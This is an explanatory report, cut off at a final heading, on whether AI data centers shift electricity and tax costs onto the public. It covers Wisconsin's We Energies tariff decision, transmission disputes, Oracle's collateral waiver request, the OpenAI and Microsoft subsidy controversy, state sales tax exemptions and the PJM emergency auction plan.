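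At public hearings in February, residents and advocates criticized the proposal and demanded that data center developers cover all of their infrastructure and energy costs, according to Sierra Club's *Wisconsin Residents and Clean Energy Advocates Urge Public Service Commission to Protect* (2026). Cassie Steiner, a campaign coordinator for the group, said it was "safest" for the data centers to own both the costs and the benefits of their plants, even if other customers gave up possible revenue. She also objected to the 500-megawatt threshold because a somewhat smaller data center would have escaped the tariff while posing the same kind of risk.

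Both sides could be right, since an arrangement can save $1.5 billion compared with ordinary rates and still cost other customers money compared with full payment. The $1.5 billion was We Energies' own estimate, and the utility had a reason to want the tariff approved because it earns a return on the plants it builds. Construction unions had an interest too. At the hearings, a representative of one electrical workers' local forecast "thousands of well-paying, union construction jobs," WisBusiness reported.

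Microsoft presented the tariff as the way it would pay its costs. In September 2025, it told neighbors of its proposed Caledonia data center that its "goal" was for its data centers to cover the cost of the energy that serves them, and pointed to We Energies' filing (Microsoft, 2025). It used the same sentence in an April 2026 presentation to Wisconsin community boards (Microsoft, 2026), three months after Brad Smith had made the goal a national promise.

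Under the original proposal, Microsoft could have kept that promise by choosing the full-benefits option. But the tariff would also have let Microsoft, Vantage or any later customer choose the cheaper option.

### The April 2026 decision

On April 24, 2026, the three commissioners unanimously approved the tariff with major changes, and the written order followed on May 21. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists most of the changes.

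| Term | We Energies' proposal | What the commission approved |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of new power plants | Data centers pay 100%, or 75% without fuel | Data centers pay 100%, including fuel |
| Customers covered | 500 megawatts or more | 100 megawatts or more |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Transmission | No minimum payment | Payment for projected or actual use, whichever is higher |
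| Collateral | None for customers rated BBB or better that pass a test of wealth, and the utility may waive it for others | Required from customers rated below A-, with no waiver by the utility |

Commissioner Kristy Nieto wanted data centers to "pay their own way, fully and transparently", nearly the words Trump had used in January. The chair, Summer Strand, said the capacity-only option exposed other customers to too much risk and uncertainty. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins objected that the option would make those customers pay early for a quarter of something they might never need and that could become a stranded asset.

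The commission could have rejected the application, but it argued that this would have been worse. Data centers have a right to service in a utility's territory, and without a special tariff they would have received it with none of these conditions. Hawkins also credited We Energies with supporting from the start an important protection that requires data centers that leave early to pay the full cost of the plants built for them.

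Wisconsin's terms are stricter about power plants than the other states'. Wisconsin makes a data center pay the full cost of specific plants, whereas Ohio's tariff makes it pay for most of the power it reserved. Wisconsin's 15-year minimum is longer than the 12 years in Ohio's tariff but shorter than the 19 in Michigan's contracts. But Wisconsin's threshold is higher than Ohio's, so a 50-megawatt data center would fall under the special rules in Ohio but not in Wisconsin.

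The commission also allowed the companies to sign up for power sources outside Wisconsin and to use somewhat more electricity than their own plants supply before they owe a premium. They must have enough generation to meet their peak demand, but VernonReporter notes that they can use existing generation, which adds nothing to the region's supply.

The tariff would not hold down wholesale prices in a shortage. The Midwest's grid operator expects that the region may need to add capacity twice as fast as it does now to avoid shortages within five years.

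#### What the companies said

Jeff Riles, who directs energy markets at Microsoft, welcomed the decision, saying the company had "always been committed to paying the costs our operations require" and that the tariff gave it a clear way to do so while investing in Wisconsin. We Energies thanked the commission for approving "our Customer Protection Plan" but did not mention that the commission had removed one of the plan's two payment options.

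Microsoft deserves credit for welcoming the rate. It had fought a tariff with a similar purpose in Ohio, and in Wisconsin it accepted stricter terms than those it had helped negotiate. But the commission added the strictest terms, which the companies had not volunteered, after customer advocates, environmental groups and its own staff asked for changes.

The changes apply only to We Energies' customers, though legislation could extend them statewide. Democrats tried to write a version of the tariff into law, but a committee blocked their bill. They won control of the legislature in November, and WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026) reports that their leaders want new rules for data centers and will start with bills their members have already written.

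### The transmission costs that remained

The decision did not stop data centers from raising other customers' transmission costs. Hawkins estimated that We Energies' existing customers would likely pay $63 million by 2027 for transmission that data centers need, and nearly $100 million by 2028. Spread evenly over 1.2 million customers, that is about $52 each by 2027 and about $83 by 2028. A typical household would pay less, because businesses use more electricity and would carry a larger share.

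Timing is part of the problem. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, must build lines and substations before a data center can open. WisBusiness reports that under federal law, utilities cannot bill the data center for transmission until it starts drawing power. Other customers may cover some of the cost in the meantime.

FERC regulates ATC's charges, so the state commission could only change how We Energies passes them on. The minimum payment recovers the cost of the lines faster and protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it forecast. The commissioners considered making data centers pay as if they were fully running from the start, which would have closed more of the gap, but they feared intruding on federal authority.

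Nieto called the minimum payment a "temporary stopgap measure", and Hawkins called it "a very minimal step in the right direction", since it does nothing for customers of other utilities that share ATC's costs. We Energies had opposed the payment, and Hawkins called its opposition "really disingenuous" from a company asking for an unprecedented tariff.

We Energies, however, says in WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans to add $2B+ in transmission* that its data center customers will pay $564 million over two years, enough to cover all their transmission costs. The utility gave few details, and Microsoft and Vantage declined to add any. Its estimate and Hawkins's could differ because they cover different costs or years, but the utility and Hawkins can't both be right about whether other customers pay anything.

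#### Microsoft's protest to federal regulators

In July, ATC and We Energies proposed a special agreement for Mount Pleasant, where ATC expects to spend more than $500 million connecting Microsoft's campus. Under the terms described in Wisconsin Public Radio's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026), We Energies would pay ATC for all the transmission capacity requested for the campus and recover the money from Microsoft under the special tariff. Payments would begin when the new equipment goes into service, even if Microsoft has not started to use it. The agreement would run for 15 years after ATC finishes the last piece of equipment.

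This looks like what Microsoft had promised to pay for, but on August 21 the company asked FERC to send the agreement to a settlement judge or reject it. The utilities had not consulted Microsoft before filing. Microsoft said the resulting agreement was full of errors and contradictions, according to Utility Dive.

Microsoft also argued that nothing in the agreement would stop We Energies' retail customers from paying for the new equipment. It cited the White House pledge it had signed in the spring and said it was "fully committed" to paying the infrastructure costs of its data centers. It also said that We Energies' parent company, WEC Energy Group, is ATC's largest shareholder, so regulators should look closely at a contract between the two.

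Microsoft's other objections concerned its own costs. It said that it could end up paying twice for the same equipment, and that the fee for leaving early could far exceed the equipment's remaining value. It also opposed letting ATC recover the cost of projects during construction. This objection is in some tension with the goal of protecting households, since the gap Hawkins described exists partly because data centers do not pay during construction. But if ATC collected the money early from all its customers, households would pay early too.

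The Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin, which represents households and small businesses, shared Microsoft's view that the agreement did too little. Corey Singletary, its director of regulatory affairs, told FERC that the minimum charge was based on ATC's standard rates. Those rates reflect the average cost of the whole system, and connecting a customer this large will almost certainly cost more. Singletary thought the proposal would probably still improve on existing practice and wanted one set of rules for all large data centers in ATC's territory, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. The state commission also told FERC that the agreements were better than past practice but "far from fully responsive" to federal concerns about cost shifting.

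An independent customer advocate's support makes Microsoft's complaint more credible. The dispute also shows a limit of the company's January promise, because Microsoft can be willing to pay and still disagree with the utility about what it owes. The ordinary rules continue to divide the cost during the dispute. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the agreement as of early December 2026.

### Oracle and the collateral

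A data center's commitment to pay for a power plant over several decades is reliable only if its finances are sound. We Energies had proposed to let a customer skip collateral if it had credit ratings of at least BBB from Standard & Poor's and Baa2 from Moody's, both of which are investment grade. The customer also needed either a net worth of twice the required collateral or readily available funds of more than ten times that amount. Under the proposal, the utility could waive these conditions.

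Steven Kihm, chief economist of the Citizens Utility Board, thought the exemption was dangerous. In *Direct Testimony of Steven Kihm on Behalf of Citizens Utility Board*, he pointed out that Moody's reaffirmed the energy trader Enron's investment-grade rating on October 29, 2001, 34 days before the company filed for bankruptcy. The phone maker BlackBerry declined more slowly, losing 95% of its market value between 2008 and 2012, and an apparent recovery during that period could have persuaded a utility to wait.

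Kihm's central argument was that the proposal might require a letter of credit too late. A company in trouble cannot easily get one worth billions of dollars, so a customer whose finances had already weakened might be unable to provide it. We Energies would also lose the security it already held if it gave a struggling customer more time and let an existing letter expire. The proposal allowed the utility to draw on an expiring letter but did not require it to.

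Another question was who would pay if the collateral ran out. If a data center left with half the cost of the $1 billion plant still unpaid, it would owe the remaining $500 million under the proposal, unless the commission allowed We Energies to transfer the plant to its other customers. Those customers would then take over the $500 million. Kihm accepted this only if they needed the power and the plant was the cheapest way to get it. Otherwise, Kihm said, the utility's shareholders should take the loss.

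The commission did not adopt Kihm's proposal to require collateral from everyone. It raised the minimum credit rating for an exemption to A- and took away the utility's power to waive the rules. It also decided that if the cost of a plant shifts to other customers, they will pay the utility a lower rate of profit on it. That gives We Energies a reason to avoid such shifts, though those customers would still pay for the plant itself.

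#### The request for an exemption

The new minimum affected Oracle, which had a BBB rating partly because it had borrowed heavily to build AI data centers. Its subsidiary at Port Washington would have to provide more than $100 million a year in cash deposits or letters of credit, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies asks Wisconsin regulators to ease data center credit standards* (2026). In June, We Energies, Vantage and Cloverleaf asked the commission to reopen the case, adopt graduated requirements that would be easier on investment-grade companies, and grant a waiver letting Oracle's subsidiary rely on its parent's guarantee.

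An affidavit from an Oracle vice president put the company's equity value at almost $600 billion and its cash at about $40 billion. We Energies argued that tens of billions of dollars of Oracle's value would have to disappear before other customers could lose anything, and that even then the power plants would still be useful. The rule would also affect Intel, Tesla and Micron, which, like Oracle, had BBB ratings, and the utility warned that it could discourage such companies from investing in Wisconsin. We Energies also said its alternative was still stricter than what another Wisconsin utility had asked of Meta.

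Maria Chavez, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, answered that Meta had not asked for new power plants, whereas the Port Washington and Mount Pleasant campuses need them. Clean Wisconsin argued that state law lets the commission approve such a special rate only if it will not harm other customers or the utility's shareholders. It also cited a fall in Oracle's shares the same week of as much as 12% in a day, a loss of $72 billion, as investors worried about the company's spending. In the previous financial year, Oracle had spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in.

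The petitioners had relied on Oracle's market value as evidence of safety, and that value had just dropped by more than a tenth within hours. Oracle was still a very large company, and the drop did not mean it would fail, but its market value was a poor substitute for cash or a bank's promise to pay.

In July the commission declined to reopen the case, so the credit and collateral rules remain in place, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State rejects bid to reopen AI data center tariff case*. Oracle therefore faces a stricter standard in Wisconsin than in Michigan, where regulators accepted its guarantee as the first protection against unpaid bills for the Saline campus.

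Five months after OpenAI cited the tariff as protection for local customers, its partners at Port Washington asked the commission to relax one of the tariff's main safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was among the petitioners. The commission refused the request, which protected other customers in a way that OpenAI's promise alone would not have.

### The November 2026 rate case

While the commission was deciding on the special tariff, We Energies asked in April to raise base electric rates for its other customers by 4.6% in 2027 and 4.5% in 2028. *Regulators Scale Back Rate Hikes for We Energies, Wisconsin Public Service* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the commission allowed 3.9% and 3.5% in early November. The approved increases compound to about 7.5%, compared with 9.3% in the request.

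WEC Energy Group expects the typical household's monthly bill to rise by $7 to $8 in 2027 and by another $6 to $7 in 2028. Together, these increases would add about $155 to $180 to the household's yearly costs by 2028. According to the Citizens Utility Board, the typical We Energies household bill already rose 33% from 2022 to 2026.

Most of the commission's savings came from costs that had little to do with data centers. It reduced what customers will pay for closed coal plants and for cost overruns on a solar and battery project, WisBusiness reported. It also cut the return We Energies may earn on its shareholders' investment from 9.8% to 9.5%. The utility had wanted 9.9%. According to Clean Economy Coalition of Wisconsin's *We Energies rate increase approved, leaving Wisconsin families facing higher energy bills* (2026), the commission also eliminated profits on cost overruns and refused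 to charge customers for millions of dollars in directors' fees.

In April, however, VernonReporter had described the requested increase as partly a way to accommodate new power plants for data centers, and suggested that the commission's decision on the special tariff might change the request. After the November vote, WEC spokesperson Brendan Conway said the commission's actions ensured that "no costs to serve data centers are shifted to other customers." He said higher rates were needed because of investments in new power generation and work to prevent outages, such as trimming trees and burying power lines.

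The evidence doesn't fully support Conway's assurance. The special tariff charges data centers for their own power plants, but Hawkins had said in April that other customers would pay for some of their transmission, and the minimum payment only partly addresses that. The Clean Economy Coalition, which includes environmental groups and businesses, also complained that We Energies was pursuing expensive gas plants for data centers and had every reason to build more than necessary. Antonio Butts, who directs a Milwaukee community group that took part in the rate case, wanted the largest customers to pay more of the cost of the shared system. Even with the special tariff, that cost is still divided among customers in rate cases.

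Household rates depend as much on how the increase is divided among customer classes as on its overall size. We Energies' request would have raised residential rates by 15.2% over two years, well above the average increase for all customers. The commission had not yet published the final rates for each class when it voted.

The available figures suggest that data centers explain only a minority of the increase. We Energies had asked for an additional $480 million over two years. The transmission cost that Hawkins expected by 2028, nearly $100 million, would equal about a fifth of that request even if the new rates included all of it. Most of the 33% rise since 2022 also came before either campus opened. Still, the commission's estimate does not support the claim that data centers cost Wisconsin households nothing.

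## The charge that the companies want subsidies

A company can pay for all of its electricity and still take public money in other ways. On January 13, 2026, the day Microsoft presented its electricity plan, the financial website ZeroHedge accused the company of wanting such money. The headline combined Trump's demand with the claim "Microsoft Joins OpenAI Subsidy Demand." In the article, which Awesome Capital's *Trump* (2026) reposts, ZeroHedge wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI were "begging" for US subsidies and would eventually want bailouts. If that is right, households could lose the money they save on electricity through their taxes.

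The word "subsidy" covers several kinds of support, which cost different people money.

| Kind of support | What the company gets | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax credit | A tax reduction worth a percentage of what it invests | Federal taxpayers, whether or not the project succeeds |
| Federal loan guarantee | Cheaper loans, because the government promises to repay the lenders if the company can't | Federal taxpayers, if the company fails |
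| State sales tax exemption | Servers and other equipment free of sales tax | State budgets, and often local ones |
| Local property tax cut | Lower taxes on a site, typically for ten years | Counties, cities and schools |
| Below-cost electricity | A price lower than the cost of serving it | The utility's other customers |

The two companies' electricity promises deal only with the last of these. Microsoft made a separate promise about property taxes.

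### What Brad Smith said about China

ZeroHedge based its claim about Microsoft on an interview Brad Smith gave to the Financial Times. Smith said that Chinese AI companies received state subsidies that let them "basically undercut American companies based on price." ZeroHedge quoted this and inferred a request for US subsidies that Smith had not made: "Translation: the US has to subsidize its own AI companies."

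Smith did ask for public money in the interview, but for Africa. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) reported his view that African countries would need investment from "international development banks" or "lending facilities" to build data centers and subsidize their electricity. Smith doubted that private capital alone could compete there with companies as heavily subsidized as China's. ZeroHedge omitted this, although it was better evidence for the charge than the remark ZeroHedge quoted.

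It is also awkward for Microsoft, because Smith supported public help with data centers' electricity costs in Africa while he was calling it unfair to ask the American public for the same help. He could answer that African countries have much less capital and that his aim was to spread access to AI. But Microsoft would probably benefit too, since it was already working with G42, the United Arab Emirates' state AI company, to build AI infrastructure in Kenya.

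Smith had taken a similar position a year earlier. In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), he wrote that the government's most important priority "won't be to match Chinese subsidies with American public spending." He wanted light regulation, export controls that let American companies expand abroad, and more federal money for basic research, mostly at universities. He said development banks and foreign aid might have a role in some developing countries. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* concluded that Smith "explicitly does not want public funds for American AI companies." That overstates his position, because he was ranking priorities and did not say Microsoft would turn down money.

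The January 2026 plan contains one request for federal help. Smith asked the government to support a national apprenticeship program and make the most of existing federal apprenticeship funding. Microsoft would benefit because it needs electricians and pipefitters, but so would the apprentices and every other company that hires them.

ZeroHedge's suspicion had some basis. The Chinese support is real and includes a national AI fund and vouchers that reduce energy costs, according to TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about, maybe even worry*. Companies often complain about a foreign rival's subsidies before asking for their own. OpenAI had made that argument to the White House less than three months earlier, and had asked for subsidies.

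### OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He proposed that the United States build 100 gigawatts a year.

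To help reach that target, he asked the administration to work with Congress on widening the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Congress created this credit in the CHIPS and Science Act to bring semiconductor factories back to the United States, and it now pays back 35% of a qualifying investment. Lehane wanted it to cover four more things:

- the supply chain for making semiconductors
- grid components such as transformers, and the specialized steel that goes into them
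- the production of AI servers
- AI data centers themselves

A company that made $10 billion of qualifying investments would get $3.5 billion back. Lehane put the planned investment in Stargate's six announced sites at more than $400 billion over three years. If every dollar qualified, the credit would come to more than $140 billion. The actual credit would almost certainly be lower, since some spending would not qualify, but Lehane did not say which parts of a data center he wanted it to cover. Much of the money would go first to the companies that own the buildings and chips, such as Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI would benefit if those companies charged it less.

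Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers of grid components and producers of materials such as copper and electrical steel. He suggested federal loans and grants for transmission lines and a national reserve of raw materials. Much of the rest of the letter concerned faster permits and quicker grid connections for data centers that can reduce their power use. These changes would cost taxpayers little.

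Some critics blurred these distinctions. In a November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act to support its "risky investments in commercial data centers." That law lets the government finance industries important to national security. Lehane had proposed using it for loans to suppliers. Data centers would benefit from cheaper and more plentiful equipment but would not receive the loans.

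An earlier OpenAI letter supports Warren's case better. In March 2025, the company recommended "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies "building AI infrastructure," as quoted in a later letter from Warren (2026) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That wording would cover data center developers as well as transformer factories.

### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, 2025, before the tax credit request had drawn much notice, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could help finance AI chips by providing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

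Suppose, for example, that a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips. Lenders want 9% interest because chips lose value quickly, but they would accept 5% if the government promised to repay whatever the company could not. The guarantee saves the company $400 million a year and at first costs taxpayers nothing. If the company then fails and the used chips sell for $3 billion, taxpayers owe the lenders the other $7 billion.

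OpenAI's finances made the suggestion alarming. In her letter to Altman, Warren cited a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments over eight years. Using OpenAI's revenue projections, she estimated that the commitments could exceed its revenue by up to $300 billion. Her estimate leaves out money from new investors, which would narrow the gap, and OpenAI's other running costs, which would widen it.

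Friar soon said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point." On November 6, Altman wrote on X that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." According to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, "that's how capitalism works."

Altman made two exceptions. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for semiconductor factories in the United States, and he thought governments might build and own computing centers if the public received the benefits. In another post, he distinguished support for domestic manufacturing from guarantees for OpenAI, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*.

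Altman's denial covered only guarantees and bailouts. He did not withdraw the request for a tax credit for data centers, so Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* could report that the company was still lobbying for financial support. ZeroHedge's *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* (2025) was harsher, adding in the rest of its headline that "He Just Wants Massive Government Subsidies." ZeroHedge was largely right on this point. A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails, whereas a tax credit costs them money even if OpenAI's plans succeed.

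### What happened to the request

techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, quickly said there would be no bailout. The next day, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

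Neither answer settled whether AI companies should receive the tax credit. Warren put that question to Sacks and Kratsios on November 18 and gave them until December 1 to reply. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reports that they had not replied by late January. Warren then asked Altman about OpenAI's requests for support, with a deadline of February 13.

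The wider credit was still only a request when Warren wrote to Altman. A narrower idea was under discussion in August 2026. *Manufacturing Growth and Grid Modernization* (O'Rear, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, examined the effects of widening a different federal credit, 45X, which rewards companies for making clean energy components in the United States. The study overlaps with OpenAI's proposal on grid equipment, but it concerns manufacturing and does not show that Congress was about to subsidize data centers.

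Data centers can already benefit from general federal energy credits. The utility DTE, for example, expects the credits to cover part of the cost of the batteries for OpenAI's Saline campus. Companies can also claim the credits for batteries that have nothing to do with AI.

### The arguments over federal credits

Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, argued against OpenAI's proposal in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). He wrote that a federal credit would come on top of state and local tax breaks, cheap land and discounted electricity. The public, he argued, would pay several times for infrastructure that a private company owned and used mainly for its own profit, and would get few permanent jobs in return.

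Leahey did not oppose industrial policy in general, but wanted AI companies, if Congress gave them a credit, to disclose every overlapping state and local deal, report their energy use, help pay for the grid and return money if they did not create the jobs they had promised. Warren likewise called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" but objected to terms that would make taxpayers bear the risk while executives and investors kept the profit.

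Lehane argued that the credit would reduce the cost of capital and attract private investment to industries where the United States depends on a few foreign suppliers. Buyers of critical equipment often had to wait more than two years. The 45X tax credit offers some precedent. O'Rear and colleagues credit it with helping to bring billions of dollars of investment to American clean energy manufacturing, though they think it leaves out important technologies.

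The argument is much stronger for transformer factories than for data centers. More transformers would shorten the wait for utilities as well as technology companies, and could make it cheaper to expand the grid for everyone. A credit for data centers would do the opposite in the short run, since it would encourage companies to build more of them and compete harder for the same scarce equipment. It would also likely reward many projects that were going ahead anyway, since Lehane wrote in his letter that OpenAI was ahead of schedule on its $500 billion plan without the credit.

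Security could still justify some help for data centers, if the country needed more of them than private companies would build. But OpenAI, Microsoft and their rivals were already building as fast as they could get power. Lehane himself identified electricity as the main limit, and a tax credit for data centers does not increase the supply of electricity.

### What states already give data centers

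Federal support for data centers was mostly a proposal, but state support was already widespread. At least 38 states had some kind of incentive program for them in June 2026, according to Jeff Cook of the accounting firm KPMG (Leddy, 2026, *States diverge on data center tax incentives*).

Sales tax exemptions can be especially valuable to data centers because they replace their equipment often. Ford (2026) explains in *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by WA Legislature* that Washington did not charge its 6.5% state sales tax on servers in most counties. The exemption saved an operator $65 million on $1 billion worth of servers, and could save about as much again when the operator replaced them three to five years later. In 2026, the legislature ended the exemption for refurbishing existing data centers but kept it for new ones (GeekWire, 2026).

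States have been bad at predicting the cost. In 2023, Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it raised the estimate to more than $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Georgia, Virginia and Texas each report losing at least $1 billion a year, and 14 states do not disclose their losses, News From The States reported, citing a study by Good Jobs First, a watchdog group critical of such incentives.

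Georgia shows how uncertain even the published figures are. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026) reported in March that a state audit projected the exemption would cost $625 million in the next fiscal year, up from $10 million in 2020. But according to Good Jobs First, Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 to $2.5 billion and expects almost $3 billion in 2027. AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you* adds that the group expects the state's exemptions to cost Georgia's local governments another $1.1 billion in 2026. The estimates may count different purchases, but a gap this large makes it hard for legislators to judge what the exemption costs.

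The audit also found that about 70% of data center construction in Georgia would have happened without the exemption. If the tax savings were spread evenly over all the construction, $438 million of the $625 million would go to projects that did not need it. The state would be paying more than $3 for every $1 that changed a company's decision.

Such exemptions can also affect electricity bills. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) notes that rapid data center growth could strain the state's grid in the short term, though it could also bring investment in aging infrastructure. A state that attracts data centers with tax breaks may therefore increase electricity demand while its utility commission tries to keep that demand from raising household rates.

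#### Whether an exemption is a subsidy

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) rejects the word "subsidy" for these exemptions. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and that data centers are getting the same treatment as other businesses. The usual reasoning is that sales tax should fall on what consumers buy. If a bakery pays tax on its oven and the customer pays tax on the bread, the state has taxed the bread twice.

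This is a serious argument, but it does not fit programs that only very large projects can use. Kentucky exempts equipment only in data center projects above a minimum investment, which ranges from $25 million in its smallest counties to $450 million in its largest. A small company with its own servers does not qualify. The minimum makes sense if the state is competing for big projects, but a state that wanted to avoid taxing business equipment would have no reason to set one.

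States compete for data centers. A representative of Cloverleaf, the developer that worked on the Port Washington campus in Wisconsin, told WPR that the industry now expects a sales tax exemption and that he knew of no state with substantial data center investment that lacked one. But if every state offers the same exemption, none gains an advantage and they all lose the revenue.

Supporters point out that a data center can still pay a lot in other taxes. Lynn McKee of Georgia State University told Bloomberg Government that a data center can bring a rural county property tax revenue equal to about a third of its budget. Kentucky exempts the equipment but taxes the electricity, and most of its counties add a 3% tax for schools. Leddy quotes a tax lawyer's estimate that the school tax from one 650-megawatt data center could more than double funding per student in one of the state's smallest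 districts.

Many states nevertheless reconsidered their programs in 2026. The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused new exemptions or applications, and Nebraska's governor ended data centers' access to the state's main incentive program. Virginia's legislature adjourned its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption. In Georgia, the Senate voted in March to end the exemption for future projects. Matt Brass, a Republican who had voted to create the exemption, led the effort. He said local opposition to a $17 billion project near his home "probably flipped me 100%." Georgia's exemption was still in force in August.

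### Microsoft's promise on property taxes

In his January plan, Smith promised that Microsoft would not ask local governments to lower their property taxes when it buys land or proposes a data center. He cited Quincy, Washington, where the company has built more than 20 data centers since 2008. Property tax revenue in the surrounding county has grown from about $60 million to more than $180 million a year over two decades, and the town has a new medical center and a renovated high school.

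The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As Georgians push back on data centers, Microsoft pitches local benefits* (2026) noted that the promise broke with Microsoft's earlier practice in Georgia, where it had sought such tax breaks. One approved in 2020 for a data center in Palmetto was worth an estimated $14.6 million over ten years, and one approved a year later for a site in East Point was worth $17.1 million.

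Microsoft then did more than it had promised. By August 2026 it was working with Fulton and Douglas counties to cancel the agreements for those two sites and a third in Douglasville, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft aims to void property tax breaks for its data centers* (2026). The agreements were partway through their ten-year terms, so Microsoft will probably owe several million dollars more in tax. It is reviewing its agreements elsewhere case by case.

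As with electricity, the change does not apply to the buildings Microsoft rents. Microsoft leases space in metro Atlanta from developers that keep their own tax breaks. One of them, EdgeConneX, received a $75 million break for a campus in Union City, more than twice the value of the Palmetto and East Point deals combined. How much Microsoft benefits from that break depends on its lease.

#### The sales tax exemptions it did not give up

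Within two days, Dakota Free Press' *No Subsidies Needed* (2026) pointed out that Smith had mentioned property taxes but not sales taxes. Microsoft can therefore keep its promise while paying no sales tax on its servers, even in Washington, the state where Quincy is located, which still exempts new data centers from that tax.

Microsoft appears to still use state exemptions. Bridget Thorne, a Fulton County commissioner, said that Microsoft had given back its property tax breaks "because the state incentives were good enough for them," though she had heard this second-hand from a county development agency. The Washington Examiner's *Large Wisconsin data center tax breaks make benefits unclear* (2025) listed sales tax relief among the benefits Wisconsin had already granted when Microsoft announced another $4 billion data center there. Neither source shows how much Microsoft saved in 2026, but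 the company has not renounced the exemptions.

Sales tax exemptions may be worth far more than what the company gave up. The Palmetto tax break averaged less than $1.5 million a year. At Georgia's 4% state rate, an exemption on $1 billion of servers saves $40 million, before counting local sales taxes.

Sales tax exemptions also weaken the local benefits that Smith described. Georgia's exemption covers county and city sales taxes as well as the state's, so a county can receive Microsoft's property tax in full and still lose sales tax revenue on the company's servers.

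### Which parts of the charge are true

ZeroHedge's headline was wrong about Microsoft. Smith did not ask for US subsidies for AI companies in the interview, and his electricity plan rejected the idea that the American public should help pay for AI's power. The accurate complaint is narrower. Microsoft supports public financing for data centers in Africa and appears to keep using state sales tax exemptions in the US while promising to pay its own way.

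The charge against OpenAI is much stronger, because the company asked in writing for a 35% federal tax credit to cover AI data centers. It never publicly asked for a bailout, but its finance chief endorsed a federal guarantee for chip financing, and Altman disowned the idea only after a public outcry. OpenAI's partners can probably also use state exemptions, since Texas, Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin all offer them and have Stargate sites.

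Neither request is for below-cost electricity, so the charge does not show that the companies' January promises were false. A company can pay the full price of its power and still accept a tax credit for the building that uses it. But if Congress adopted OpenAI's proposal, federal taxpayers would cover up to 35% of a data center's cost, even if the data center did not raise its neighbors' electricity bills.

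## The plan for a special power auction in the PJM grid

On January 16, 2026, four days after Trump's post, his administration first tried to put the demand into practice. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the governors of PJM's 13 states published a Statement of Principles. In it, they called on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and on the states to make data centers pay for them. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* dates the signing to January 15.

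Microsoft's January plan had left out the capacity market, which the White House and the governors were trying to fix.

The governors, who came from both parties, had been pressing PJM before the White House joined them. Their campaign dates back to at least June 2025, when their staffs met in Washington to discuss rising prices. That September, 11 of them announced a joint group to win states and consumers more say in PJM's decisions. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had threatened to take his state out of PJM if costs kept climbing.

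### What the signers wanted

The signers wanted PJM to hold the auction by September 2026, buy only new capacity and guarantee its price for 15 years. The Department of Energy expected this to produce more than $15 billion of new plants. In *Emergency power auction to support AI boom pushed by Trump*, Dlouhy and Malik cite an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the money could add 7.5 gigawatts, which works out at $2 billion per gigawatt.

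Data centers would pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not", according to the department's fact sheet. If a data center closed early, other customers would not have to pay its share. A data center could avoid the charge by buying new capacity itself or by agreeing to cut its use when power was short.

The signers also wanted to limit what existing plants could earn. They asked PJM to keep the price cap and price floor from its two previous auctions for the next two, which cover June 2028 to May 2030.

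Some other requests concerned PJM's procedures. PJM would count a planned data center in its demand forecast only if the developer had made a real commitment, such as a signed service agreement or collateral. It would also finish each study of a new plant's grid connection within 150 days. The National Governors Association cites a finding by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, that projects that began operating in 2025 had spent an average of more than eight years getting connected.

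The administration was inconsistent about how much households would pay. In a press release, Burgum said the plan would power the region "without charging its citizens a cent". The release also said the aim was to make data centers "pay more for new generation than residential customers", which would allow households to be charged something.

### Why builders want a long contract

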